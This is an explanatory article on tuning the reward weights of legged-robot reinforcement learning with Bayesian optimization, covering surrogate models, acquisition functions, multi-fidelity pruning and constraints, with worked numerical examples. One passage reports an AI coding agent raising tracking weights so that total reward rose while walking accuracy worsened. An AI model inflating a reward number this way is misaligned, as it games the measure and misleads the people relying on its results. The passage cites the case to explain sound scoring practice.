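# Bayesian optimization of robot reward weights against simulation and hardware scores

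## Reward weights, training runs and the outer score

Bayesian optimization can automate the choice of robot reward weights, which engineers otherwise make by trial and error. A robot that learns to walk by reinforcement learning practises in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at every moment. The reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, with credit for walking at the right speed and deductions for straining the motors or skidding. The weights affect how the robot ends up moving, and there is no theory for calculating the right values. A search program can choose them instead. It picks a set of weights, trains a walking controller with them, and scores the finished controller on a separate measure, such as how often it falls. In Bayesian optimization, the program then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick the next set.

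### One robot and a five-term reward

Suppose a four-legged robot must walk at whatever speed an operator commands. Its *policy* is the program, usually a small neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For the quadrupeds in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the policy takes in 48 numbers (body speed and tilt, joint angles and speeds, the commanded velocity, and its own previous output) and outputs a target position for each of 12 joints, 50 times a second.

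A robot with an untrained policy falls over immediately, so training takes place in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. In one attempt, called an *episode*, the robot starts on its feet and the policy controls it until it falls or time runs out. The same work runs 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and limits each episode to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of walking. The simulator computes the reward at each step, and the training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the network to favor actions that led to more reward. One training run repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times.

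Suppose the reward has five *reward terms*, each multiplied by its own *reward weight* before the simulator adds them up:

- velocity tracking, e^(−‖v − v_cmd‖²/σ²), which equals 1 when the velocity v matches the command v_cmd and sinks towards 0 as the gap grows (σ sets how fast)
- torque, the sum of the squared joint torques
- action smoothness, the size of the change from one motor command to the next
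- orientation, how far the body tilts away from level
- foot slip, the sideways speed of any foot that is touching the ground

The first weight is positive and the other four are negative. Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Lab includes default weights for several robots. Its defaults for Spot, a Boston Dynamics quadruped, cover fifteen terms, including all five of these, with weights of 5.0, −0.0005, −1.0, −3.0 and −0.5. It is hard to judge a term's importance from its weight, because the terms have different units and torque values can be large. The defaults also don't transfer between robots. The torque penalty for the small Unitree Go1 is eight times the one for the heavier ANYmal-D.

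### The problem in symbols

Write w for the list of five weights and A for the training algorithm, with everything else about training (simulator, network size, number of steps) held fixed. A(w) is then the policy that comes out of a training run under the weights w. That run is the *inner loop*. It looks for a policy π with a high value of

J_w(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅) ],

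where r₁ to r₅ are the values of the terms at step t, γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over episodes. The *outer loop* is the search over weights. It looks for

w* = arg max F(A(w)), over all w in W,

where W holds the ranges within which each weight may vary and F is the *outer score*, a measure of the finished policy that does not depend on w. Each w that the outer loop tries is a *candidate*.

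Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, set the problem up this way and let the outer loop choose settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, along with the weights. Their F is the average, over episodes, of a score for the whole episode. A second version subtracts the standard deviation, so that a consistent policy can beat an erratic one with a slightly better average. They also treat the overall scale of the reward as a separate number. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change how J_w ranks policies, but the scale still affects training with some algorithms. Soft actor-critic, one of the two they tested, explores differently when the reward grows or shrinks.

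A(w) also depends on the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random draws for the network's initial parameters, the robots' starting poses and the exploratory actions. With a different seed, the same reward weights give a different policy, sometimes a noticeably worse one. Dierkes and colleagues therefore averaged each candidate's score over three seeds and retrained the final choice on ten more. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) had a language model write the whole reward function as code, searched under one seed and retrained the selected rewards on five others. Searching under one seed saves computation, but the winning reward may suit that seed better than the task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) raises this possibility about its own search results.

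Li and colleagues write that the outer score as a function of the reward "admits no analytic form". Getting from w to F(A(w)) takes an entire training run, with its simulated footfalls and random draws, and then a test, which nobody can write as an expression in w₁ to w₅. Gradient ascent also fails, because a score that counts falls over a fixed set of test episodes changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. One could estimate a slope by changing one weight at a time and retraining, but with five weights that takes six training runs. Li and colleagues measured an average of 72 minutes to train and evaluate one candidate for ANYmal-D on flat ground, so a single estimate would take over seven hours if the runs went one after another, and random variation between seeds could easily hide the effect of a small change in a weight.

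### Why the training reward cannot be the outer score

The training algorithm already produces a total reward for each run, but comparing candidates by that number can be misleading, as the invented figures below illustrate. In the second run, the engineer has doubled the tracking weight and left the other weights unchanged.

| Reward term | Weight, run 1 | Mean value, run 1 | Reward per step, run 1 | Weight, run 2 | Mean value, run 2 | Reward per step, run 2 |
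|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Torque | −0.0001 | 1,000 | −0.10 | −0.0001 | 1,100 | −0.11 |
| Action smoothness | −0.01 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 6 | −0.06 |
| Orientation | −2.5 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −2.5 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Foot slip | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | | | 1.24 |

Over an episode of 1,000 steps, each under its own run's weights, the first robot earns a total reward of 500 and the second earns 1,240. But the second robot follows the command slightly less well, works its motors harder and moves more jerkily. Under the first run's weights, the second robot would earn 0.46 per step and the first 0.50, which ranks them correctly. But a fixed set of weights used to score every candidate is already an outer score, and someone has to choose those weights too.

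In general, J_w for any one policy is a weighted sum, Σ w_i G_i, where G_i is the discounted total of term i. The tracking term is never negative, so raising its weight cannot lower the best attainable J_w, and neither can weakening a penalty. An outer loop that maximized training reward would therefore move to the edge of its search ranges, choosing the largest tracking weight and the weakest penalties regardless of how the robot moved.

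Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, recorded a real case. They had an AI coding agent tune the rewards of a simulated quadruped over more than 70 experiments. Their best configuration reached a total reward of 153.4 and a velocity error of 0.263. When the agent then raised the two tracking weights to 8.0 and 4.0, the reward climbed to 174.1 and the error worsened to 0.282. The size of that worsening is uncertain. The reruns of the best configuration all gave 0.263 to three decimals, which looks more like a replay under one seed than like fresh trainings, so the spread between seeds is unknown. The inflated reward is a safer finding. An earlier increase in the tracking weights, from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5, took the total from about 116 to about 155, while the tracking term divided by its own weight stayed near 0.88. (Khandelwal and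 Gupta are not consistent about the velocity error in that step: in one passage it falls, in another it rises.)

Reward totals for different robots are not comparable either. With the Isaac Lab defaults, Spot collects about 350 per episode and ANYmal-D about 25, but this gap reflects the two reward definitions and does not show which robot walks better.

### The scores in common use

An outer score has to mean the same thing for every candidate. The usual ones are physical measurements or counts.

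| Outer score | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Root-mean-square gap between commanded and actual velocity | m/s |
| Mean power | Torque times joint speed, added over the joints and averaged over time | W |
| Cost of transport | Energy used, divided by weight times distance travelled | none |
| Fall rate | Share of episodes that end in a fall | % |
| Task success | Share of attempts that meet a yes-or-no condition | % |
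| Hardware trial | One of the above, or time or distance until the machine stops, on the physical robot | m/s, %, minutes, km |

Each measure has variants, so two papers may use the same name for different measures. *TACT-ful* (2026), on humanoids that carry loads, uses the tracking error exactly as in the table. Li and colleagues add a *fall charge*, which counts the full commanded speed as error for every step that a fall cuts from an episode. Suppose the command is 1 m/s and a robot falls halfway through the episode. If its average error was 0.1 m/s over the steps it walked, its error over the full episode with the charge is 0.55 m/s.

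Cost of transport is E/(mgd), where E is energy, m is mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and d is distance. It also equals P/(mgv), where P is average power and v is average speed. A 15 kg robot that draws 150 W at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of about 1.0. The units cancel, so heavy and light robots can be compared on the same scale. The papers differ on which energy and which robots to count. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) leaves out every robot that fails to finish its 10 m course, whereas *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) includes robots that fall, counting them up to the moment of the fall. *TransCurriculum* (2026) adds up torque times joint speed with its sign, so braking lowers the total, while the power figure in *TACT-ful* uses absolute values.

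The definition of "success" varies the most. It means crossing the 10 m without a fall in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, an average speed within 15% of the command in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, and a run without a crash, tip, fall or gait failure in *TransCurriculum*. Some scores multiply several measures. For example, *ROOT* (2026) scores two simple simulated runners by mean forward velocity times mean survival, computed from the simulator's state and independently of the reward that trained the policy. Each of these choices creates its own loophole, which a search may find.

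The same quantities take much more work to collect on hardware. The morphology work ran ten 60-second trials per robot and measured tracking errors of 0.28 m/s on ANYmal-D and 0.31 m/s on the Go1 for policies trained on that robot alone. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a Unitree Go2 could walk with 5 kg on its back. A baseline policy overheated a motor after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. A policy trained with a penalty on predicted motor temperature lasted 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery ran down.

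### Too sparse to train on, good enough to rank

Training directly on task success, without other reward terms, can work poorly even when success is all the engineer wants. Li and colleagues tested this on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks or opening a bottle. Policies trained with only the success indicator as the reward succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, compared with 91.8% for policies trained in the same configuration with rewards found by their search. The 91.8% is somewhat inflated because it averages the best result among up to 128 candidates on each task, but this selection cannot explain much of the gap.

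Training needs a reward that shows which small changes in behaviour help. If the only reward is for stacking a block, a beginner that never stacks one receives zero for both a near miss and a wild swing, so it has nothing to learn from. The outer loop needs only one number for each finished policy, because the denser reward terms have already guided training. If one set of weights yields a robot that succeeds in 40% of test episodes and another yields 70%, the outer loop can rank them, even though no single step of any episode carried that information. Dierkes and colleagues likewise note that the task objective is not used in training, so it can be much sparser than the reward, and that sparse objectives are usually easy to state. When every candidate scores zero, however, the outer loop cannot rank them, and a graded score such as the fall-charged tracking error works better.

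### What the engineer still decides

Tuning by hand is the same two-level search with a person in the outer loop. The engineer trains a policy, looks at the reward curves and a video, changes a weight or two and trains again. Ségas and colleagues wanted a strong baseline, so they added a penalty on squared torque with weight −0.0003, the largest at which their policies still learned to walk on all terrains. A person can manage one weight at a time, but tuning several together is harder because the best value of one depends on the others. In Khandelwal and Gupta's experiments, height and orientation penalties of −10 each, combined with a contact-force penalty of −0.1, produced policies that collapsed immediately. A later set of weights kept the same height and orientation penalties but used stronger tracking rewards and a far lighter contact penalty, and it produced one of their best robots.

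An automatic outer loop chooses the next weights and compares the results, but the engineer still picks the reward terms, the range for each weight and the outer score. The ranges can matter as much as the search. Khandelwal and Gupta found that stronger height and orientation penalties improved tracking up to −10 but ruined it at −12. A search that stopped at −5 would have missed the best setting, and one that extended to −50 would have used most of its training runs on robots that never learned to walk.

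## How Bayesian optimization chooses the next weights

Once the engineer has fixed the reward terms, the ranges and the outer score, the outer loop chooses which weights to train with next. Bayesian optimization bases this choice on all earlier results, which random search ignores. It fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that is fast to evaluate, to predict the outer score of untried weights and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. An *acquisition function* then uses these predictions and uncertainties to choose the next candidate.

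Roboticists mostly use Bayesian optimization to tune controllers directly, without reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that ran it on physical machines. The earliest, from 2007, tuned the gait of a walking robot. The review's advice only partly applies to reward weights, because testing a set of weights takes a whole training run and a test, while each evaluation in those studies is a short run of the machine.

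### The loop, step by step

1. Pick a few initial candidates, at random or spread evenly over the ranges. Train a policy with each and record its outer score.
2. Fit the surrogate model to every pair of weights and score so far.
3. Find the weights at which the acquisition function is highest. This needs no training, so it is quick.
4. Train a policy with those weights and score it.
5. Add the new pair to the data and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out, or when the expected gain from another run is too small to matter.
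6. Return the candidate with the best predicted score.

Step 6 uses the predicted score because an observed score includes luck. A good seed can put a mediocre candidate at the top of the list. This is a form of the winner's curse, the overestimate that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Stenger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the candidate with the best surrogate prediction among those already tried. They also recommend rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1 and standardizing the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before each fit.

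### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown score as a random function. At every point x it gives a normal distribution for the score, and a *kernel* k(x, x′) sets how strongly the scores at two points go together. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance s² sets how far scores can vary from their average. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two candidates' scores fades with the distance between them. The correlation is 0.61 for candidates one length scale apart and 0.01 for candidates three length scales apart.

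Suppose the outer loop has scored n candidates and the list y holds their scores. Write K for the n × n table of kernel values between those candidates, k_x for the list of kernel values between a new point x and each of them, and σₙ² for the variance of the noise in one score. The prediction at x then has

mean μ(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k_x

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance starts at s² and shrinks near candidates that already have a score, whatever that score was. Far from all the data, the mean returns to zero and the variance to s². The arithmetic grows with the cube of n, which is no obstacle for a hundred training runs.

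The outer loop usually estimates ℓ, s² and σₙ² from the scores. With only a few scores, the estimates can be implausible, such as a noise level near zero, so Stenger and colleagues suggest adding a mild prior that keeps them in a sensible range. They also suggest a separate length scale for each parameter, because the score may change a lot with one parameter and very little with another. For the kernel, they accept either the squared exponential or the Matérn family, which allows rougher functions.

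### The acquisition function

Always picking the highest predicted mean would keep the search close to what already works, and always picking the highest variance would ignore the scores. *Expected improvement* takes both into account. Let f⁺ be the best score so far. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new score would exceed f⁺, with any shortfall counted as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f⁺)/σ.

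Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The simpler *upper confidence bound* is μ(x) + βσ(x). The user sets β, and larger values favor unexplored regions.

Two other rules are *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random function from the Gaussian process and picks its highest point, and *max-value entropy search*, which picks the candidate whose score would reveal most about how high the best score can be. Stenger and colleagues recommend max-value entropy search for noisy problems with few parameters, and a logarithmic version of expected improvement for problems with many parameters and little noise. They call these recommendations a starting point, and the evidence for them is thin. In a benchmark they cite of ten simulated controllers, expected improvement and max-value entropy search did about equally well, and upper confidence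 bound did slightly worse.

### One weight, worked by hand

This example uses invented figures and tunes only the torque penalty. The variable x is the base-10 logarithm of the penalty's weight, so x = −3 means a weight of 0.001. The engineer allows x to range from −6 to −2. Two training runs have given standardized scores of −0.5 at x = −5 and 0.5 at x = −3, where higher is better. The model uses s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σₙ² = 0.1.

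The two scored candidates lie 2 apart, so the kernel value between them is e⁻² = 0.135. The matrix K + σₙ²I has 1.1 on its diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere.

At x = −4, both scored candidates are one length scale away, so both kernel values are 0.607. Solving the equations gives each observed score a coefficient of 0.607/(1.1 + 0.135) = 0.491. The mean is 0.491 × (−0.5) + 0.491 × 0.5 = 0. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.491 × 0.607 = 0.404, so the standard deviation is 0.64.

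At x = −2, the kernel value is 0.011 with x = −5 and 0.607 with x = −3. The corresponding coefficients are −0.059 and 0.559. The mean is 0.029 + 0.279 = 0.31, the variance is 0.66, and the standard deviation is 0.81.

The best score so far is f⁺ = 0.5. Expected improvement at x = −4 is −0.5 × 0.216 + 0.636 × 0.293 = 0.08. At x = −2 it is −0.191 × 0.407 + 0.814 × 0.388 = 0.24. The table also shows two more points and the upper confidence bound with β = 2.

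| x | Torque weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.000001 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| −4 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| −3 (again) | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

Both rules choose x = −2, the upper edge of the range. The predicted mean is higher there than at −4 because −2 is close to the good score and far from the bad one. The uncertainty is also larger because −2 has a scored neighbor on only one side, and it would be larger even if the two scores were equal. If the engineer had allowed x to reach −1, expected improvement would have peaked near −1.8, because farther out the predicted mean falls back to zero and the uncertainty is already near its maximum.

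In the row for x = −3, the run scored 0.5, but the model predicts 0.45 because it attributes part of the good score to noise. The textbook formula for expected improvement assumes noise-free scores, and Stenger and colleagues warn against using it unchanged when scores are noisy, although many robotics studies do. Using 0.45 instead of 0.5 as the score to beat changes the two figures to 0.09 and 0.26 but does not change the choice.

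Suppose the policy trained at x = −2 barely moves and scores −1.0 on the same scale. Refitting the model to the three scores puts the highest expected improvement in the range, 0.22, near x = −3.6, where the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.51. The low score has therefore moved the search to the other side of the best weight so far, and the next candidate is a torque weight of about 0.00025.

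### Early candidates land on the edges

If each weight has a minimum and a maximum, five weights define a box with 32 corners, and fifteen define one with 32,768. The corners tend to be the points farthest from any data, so the model's variance is highest there. With few scores, the predicted mean is almost flat, so expected improvement and upper confidence bound both depend mostly on the variance and tend to be highest near the corners.

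In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) traced this behavior on a three-dimensional grid of 1,331 points. They gave the surrogate the exact kernel that had generated the test function, so a bad model could not be the cause. Starting from one random point, expected improvement tended to try the far corners first, although the best point lay well inside the grid. It needed about 94 evaluations on average to find that point, including the initial one. The total fell to about 76 with 16 random initial points and rose to 81 with 35. The number of initial points barely affected Thompson sampling, which performed worse overall.

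The best number of initial candidates to train is not settled. Cheon and colleagues advise erring on the high side, but in their four-dimensional test the best number was only about three. Stenger and colleagues recommend d + 4 for d parameters. For fifteen reward weights that means 19 training runs, or about 23 hours at the 72 minutes per candidate that Li and colleagues measured for ANYmal-D. Both recommendations come from test functions and controller tuning. Spreading the initial points evenly helps without adding training runs. In the four-dimensional test, it saved between 1.4 and 2 evaluations compared with random points.

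Testing candidates at the edge of the search box is an inefficient way to learn about reward weights. Setting every penalty to its maximum, for example, takes a full training run and is likely to produce a robot that stands still or collapses. For problems whose best point is known to lie inside the box, Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, add artificial data at the boundary to indicate that the score gets worse towards the edge. For reward weights, that assumption fails when the engineer has set a range too narrow. Antonin Raffin (2025), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning*, recommends widening the range if the best runs sit close to a limit.

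Another response is to change the acquisition function as the search proceeds. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient and Versatile Quadrupedal Skating* for a Unitree Go1 with an unpowered wheel on each foot. Their outer loop searched over wheel mounting angles rather than reward weights, but the structure is the same because every candidate needed its own policy trained with PPO. They began with upper confidence bound and a large β to cover the range, lowered β step by step, and finished with expected improvement to refine the best designs.

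Their problem was small, with one angle in the first search and two in the second. The outer score was a cost of transport computed from squared torque, averaged over 4,096 simulated robots and 1,000 steps. The two-angle design scored 14.6% lower than the one-angle design. None of their four experiments compares the phased schedule with expected improvement alone, so the result supports training a policy inside the outer loop but is weak evidence about the schedule. They also took the score from the policy's training episodes, which avoids a separate test but includes the effects of random exploration during training.

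### What reward weights add to the problem

**Scales.** Spot's default weights differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000. If a search draws a torque weight uniformly between 0.000001 and 0.01, about 90% of the draws land above 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, each of the four factor-of-ten intervals gets a quarter of the draws. The kernel also works better on a logarithmic scale, because a step from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.001 to 0.01. Raffin recommends sampling the learning rate logarithmically, from a tenth of the default to ten times it, and the same range suits a reward weight with a known default. Dierkes and colleagues, however, used logarithmic scales for the learning rate and the discount factor but uniform scales for their reward weights.

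A weight searched on a log scale cannot be zero or change sign, so the engineer has to fix the sign of each term beforehand and add a separate on/off choice for any term that might be useless.

Multiplying all five weights by ten does not change how policies rank, but it moves the weights √5 ≈ 2.2 units on base-10 logarithmic axes. A surrogate with a length scale of 1 then assumes almost no correlation between the scores at these two points, so the search can repeat training runs on the same trade-off. Fixing the tracking weight at 1 and searching only the other four removes this redundancy.

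The engineer still has to choose the reward's scale, and its effect depends on the learning algorithm. PPO updates the policy with *advantages*, estimates of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, implementations typically subtract the mean of the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, so multiplying the reward by ten cancels out there. It still affects the value network, which learns to predict future reward, because the network's targets grow tenfold and its squared errors a hundredfold.

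*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) tests reward scaling with a simpler relative of PPO. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread improved results when the value network got 1 or 10 training steps per round, but made no significant difference when it got 100. The scale mattered because the value network had not caught up. It matters in soft actor-critic for a different reason, which is that the algorithm adds a bonus for random behavior to the reward, and larger rewards make that bonus relatively smaller. Dierkes and colleagues searched over the scale only for soft actor-critic on two walking tasks and kept it at 1 everywhere else.

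**Seed noise.** The Gaussian process accounts for noisy scores through the noise variance σₙ². Averaging three seeds per candidate cuts the noise variance to a third, but the same number of runs then covers only a third as many candidates. Stenger and colleagues suggest measuring the noise first by repeating one initial setting several times. The standard model also uses the same noise variance for every setting, but scores can vary far more near a setting where robots start to collapse, because some seeds may walk and others fall.

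With a fixed seed, a deterministic simulator returns the same score whenever a run is repeated, but a tiny change in a weight can still make the score jump. Stenger and colleagues call this deterministic noise and point out that the acquisition function needs to handle it explicitly, since evaluating the same point again gives no new information. Raffin runs each candidate once during the search, then repeats the top few to separate lucky seeds from settings that work consistently.

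Some weights crash the training numerically and leave no score, and others produce a robot that falls at once. Giving failed runs a very bad fixed score can ruin the surrogate's predictions at other weights, because a smooth function has to swing upward before such a steep drop. In the worked example, suppose the run at x = −2 had received −10 instead of −1.0. With the same kernel settings, the model would then predict −0.3 at x = −3, where it had seen 0.5, and 2.3 at x = −4, which is more than four times the best score on record.

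Stenger and colleagues list gentler ways to handle a crash. One uses the data from before the crash, as a tracking error with a penalty for falling does. Another assigns an artificial score based on the model's own pessimistic prediction. In the example, a score two standard deviations below the mean at x = −2 would be −1.3. A third trains a classifier to predict which settings fail, but this requires fitting a second model.

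Khandelwal and Gupta found that the score changed abruptly as they varied their height and orientation penalties. It changed more smoothly with the gait weight. The best gait weight was 0.5, with a tracking error of 0.263, and the error was only slightly higher at 0.25 (0.272). A kernel with one length scale per weight fits the smooth gait curve well but fits the abrupt change in the penalties poorly.

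Most of the 110 hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, but a reward with ten to twenty terms has more weights than that. If every weight's range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random candidates averages d/6, where d is the number of weights. With a length scale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.19 when d = 5 and 0.007 when d = 15. With 15 weights, a finished run therefore gives almost no information about a typical untried candidate, and the model's prediction for that candidate is close to a guess.

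Longer length scales counteract this. A length scale of 0.87 restores the 0.19 at d = 15, and Stenger and colleagues report that priors favoring long length scales have done well in high-dimensional simulated tests, some with more than 100 parameters. Such a prior assumes that the score changes slowly with most of the weights. *Local* Bayesian optimization instead searches a small box around the best candidate, enlarging the box after successes and shrinking it after failures. This suits an engineer who already has weights that work, but the result depends on the starting point. The simplest measure is to start with few parameters and add more only as needed, as Raffin advises.

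### Tree-structured Parzen estimators

Optuna, a Python library for this kind of search, often uses a *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) where other programs use a Gaussian process. A TPE models which weights tend to go with good scores, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score from the weights. The TPE splits the finished runs into the best fraction (say, the top tenth) and the rest, and fits a smooth density to each group, l(x) for the good runs and g(x) for the others. It then draws a few dozen values from l and proposes the one with the largest ratio l(x)/g(x). Under the method's assumptions, this ratio is highest where expected improvement is highest.

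Suppose forty runs have varied the torque weight, and the best four have x between −4 and −3. At x = −3.5, the density is 0.9 among the good runs and 0.3 among the rest, a ratio of 3. At x = −2, the densities are 0.05 and 0.25, a ratio of 0.2, so the TPE proposes a value near −3.5.

The "tree" in the name refers to parameters that exist only under certain choices, which suits reward terms that the search can switch on or off. TPEs also handle categorical parameters without special treatment and need little computation. Their usual form fits a separate density to each parameter, so it misses combinations. If strong orientation penalties work only alongside a light contact penalty, separate densities can show that both values appear among the good runs but not that they appear together. Optuna has an option that fits the parameters jointly.

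In a small example, Raffin used a TPE to tune four settings of PPO, none of them reward weights, on a simulated pendulum. The default settings reached an average return of about −1,000. After 21 runs and two minutes of computing, the search had found settings that reached −198, close to the best possible. A *pruner* stopped runs that were doing worse than the median of earlier runs at the same stage, but never in the first third of training. Stenger and colleagues found that only one of the 110 studies used a TPE on hardware, and they know of no thorough comparison of TPEs with Gaussian processes on robotics problems.

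### Short training runs as a filter

Pruning is one way to avoid fully training every bad candidate. Searches of this kind are called *multi-fidelity*, where fidelity means how complete and realistic an evaluation is. *Successive halving* prunes systematically. It trains many candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction 1/η, trains those η times as long, and repeats. With 81 candidates, η = 3 and a full run of 81 units of training, the rounds are 81 candidates at 1 unit each, 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 3 at 27 and 1 at 81. Each round uses 81 units, so the procedure uses 405, as much as five full runs. Training all 81 candidates to the end would use 6,561.

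The method has to guess how short the first round can be. *Hyperband* hedges by running several versions, which it calls brackets. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the formula for this example, and it produces five brackets:

| Bracket | Initial candidates | Training units in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 |
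| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 0 | 5 | 81 |

Bracket 0 trains all five of its candidates in full, which protects against misleading short runs. Hyperband draws its candidates at random. *BOHB* (Bayesian optimization and Hyperband) draws most of them from a surrogate fitted to earlier results, and DEHB, which Dierkes and colleagues used, generates them from earlier candidates by an evolutionary method.

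*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that successive halving has beaten Bayesian optimization restricted to full runs in several comparisons, but that it relies on short runs ranking candidates roughly as long runs do. *FlexHB* (2024) shows how this can fail. In one test, successive halving stopped a considerable share of the candidates in the good region and let quite a few poor ones continue. *FlexHB* proposes ranking each candidate against all earlier ones that reached the same stage, so that a good candidate in a strong group still has a chance to continue.

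Short training runs can misrank reward weights. Heavy penalties on torque and jerky motion can slow early learning, because a robot that stands still avoids most of them. Suppose candidate A, with light penalties, has a tracking error of 0.35 m/s after a third of training and 0.30 m/s at the end, while candidate B, with heavier penalties, has 0.45 and then 0.25. If successive halving compares them after a third of training, it discards B, which would have finished with the lower error. If the outer score measures energy use, short runs also favor policies that have barely learned to move. Before relying on successive halving, the engineer can train about ten varied candidates to the end, save their scores at a ninth and a third of the way, and compare those rankings with the final one.

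A training curriculum, which starts with easy conditions and adds harder ones later, also causes misranking. Radulov, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation*, while searching for the best spoon shape for a robot arm that dispenses powder. Like the skating work, this study searched over hardware designs, not reward weights. The candidates varied in bowl width, bowl depth and the heights of 14 rim spikes, with four options for each spike. The outer loop trained policies for each shape with soft actor-critic, using 330 episodes for short runs and 3,000 for full runs.

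An earlier version of their training method moved from free-flowing powders to stickier ones. Under successive halving, short runs would have covered only the easy powders, so the first round would have ranked spoons on those alone, and the ranking would have shifted as candidates advanced. They replaced the curriculum with powders drawn at random from the full range, so that short and long runs estimate the same quantity. A locomotion curriculum that moves from flat ground to stairs creates the same problem when tuning reward weights. However, some tasks are hard to learn without a curriculum.

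Radulov and colleagues also changed the reward to match the outer score, the final weighing error. Their earlier reward penalized the robot for the remaining error at every step, which encouraged fast pouring and sometimes overshooting. The new one rewards each reduction in error by (Δₜ₋₁ − Δₜ)/w, where Δ is the error in milligrams and w is the target weight. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to 1 − Δ_T/w, which depends only on the final error Δ_T.

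The search used a version of BOHB with a random forest as the surrogate and expected improvement as the acquisition function. It covered 106 shapes with a budget of 200,000 episodes, which took 7.85 days on four workstations. In a second search, a new shape could start from the saved policy of a similar one and train for a third as long, which raised the count to 136. The best shape from this search had an average error of 0.81 mg on a physical robot, compared with 1.93 mg for a standard spoon. These tests had a 15 mg target and included ten runs on each of four powders.

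The first search had found the same shape, which scored 0.91 mg with a separately trained policy. Radulov and colleagues attribute the 0.10 mg difference largely to policy seeds. The gap to the standard spoon is about ten times that difference, but the gaps among their best shapes are only one to three times that size, so the ranking of those shapes is uncertain. Simulation had also put a different shape first in both searches.

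### Constraints and several scores at once

An outer score that measures only energy use rewards a robot for standing still. Stenger and colleagues describe the same problem in controller tuning, where minimizing energy without limiting tracking error drives every control gain to zero. A constrained search sets a limit separately from the score, for example "lowest cost of transport, subject to a fall rate of at most 5%". It fits a second surrogate to the fall rate and multiplies each candidate's expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets the limit.

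Suppose the second surrogate in the worked example predicts a fall rate of 9% at x = −2 and 3% at x = −4, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The probability of staying within the 5% limit is then 0.16 at x = −2 and 0.69 at x = −4. Multiplying these by the expected improvements of 0.24 and 0.08 gives 0.04 and 0.05, so the search now chooses x = −4 over x = −2. This form of expected improvement needs at least one candidate that meets the limit, since otherwise there is no valid score to improve on. A constrained version of max-value entropy search avoids that requirement. Either method may still train candidates that break the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but can damage a physical robot.

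Multi-objective search produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the engineer chooses among them at the end. Suppose one policy has a tracking error of 0.20 m/s and a cost of transport of 1.2, a second has 0.30 m/s and 0.8, and a third has 0.35 m/s and 1.0. The second beats the third on both measures, so the third drops out. Neither of the remaining two beats the other on both measures, so together they form the *Pareto set*. The goal of the search is to enlarge the *hypervolume*, the area that this set covers relative to a poor reference point. With a reference point of 0.5 m/s and 1.5, the two policies cover an area of 0.17, and a new policy with 0.25 m/s and 0.9 would raise it to 0.185.

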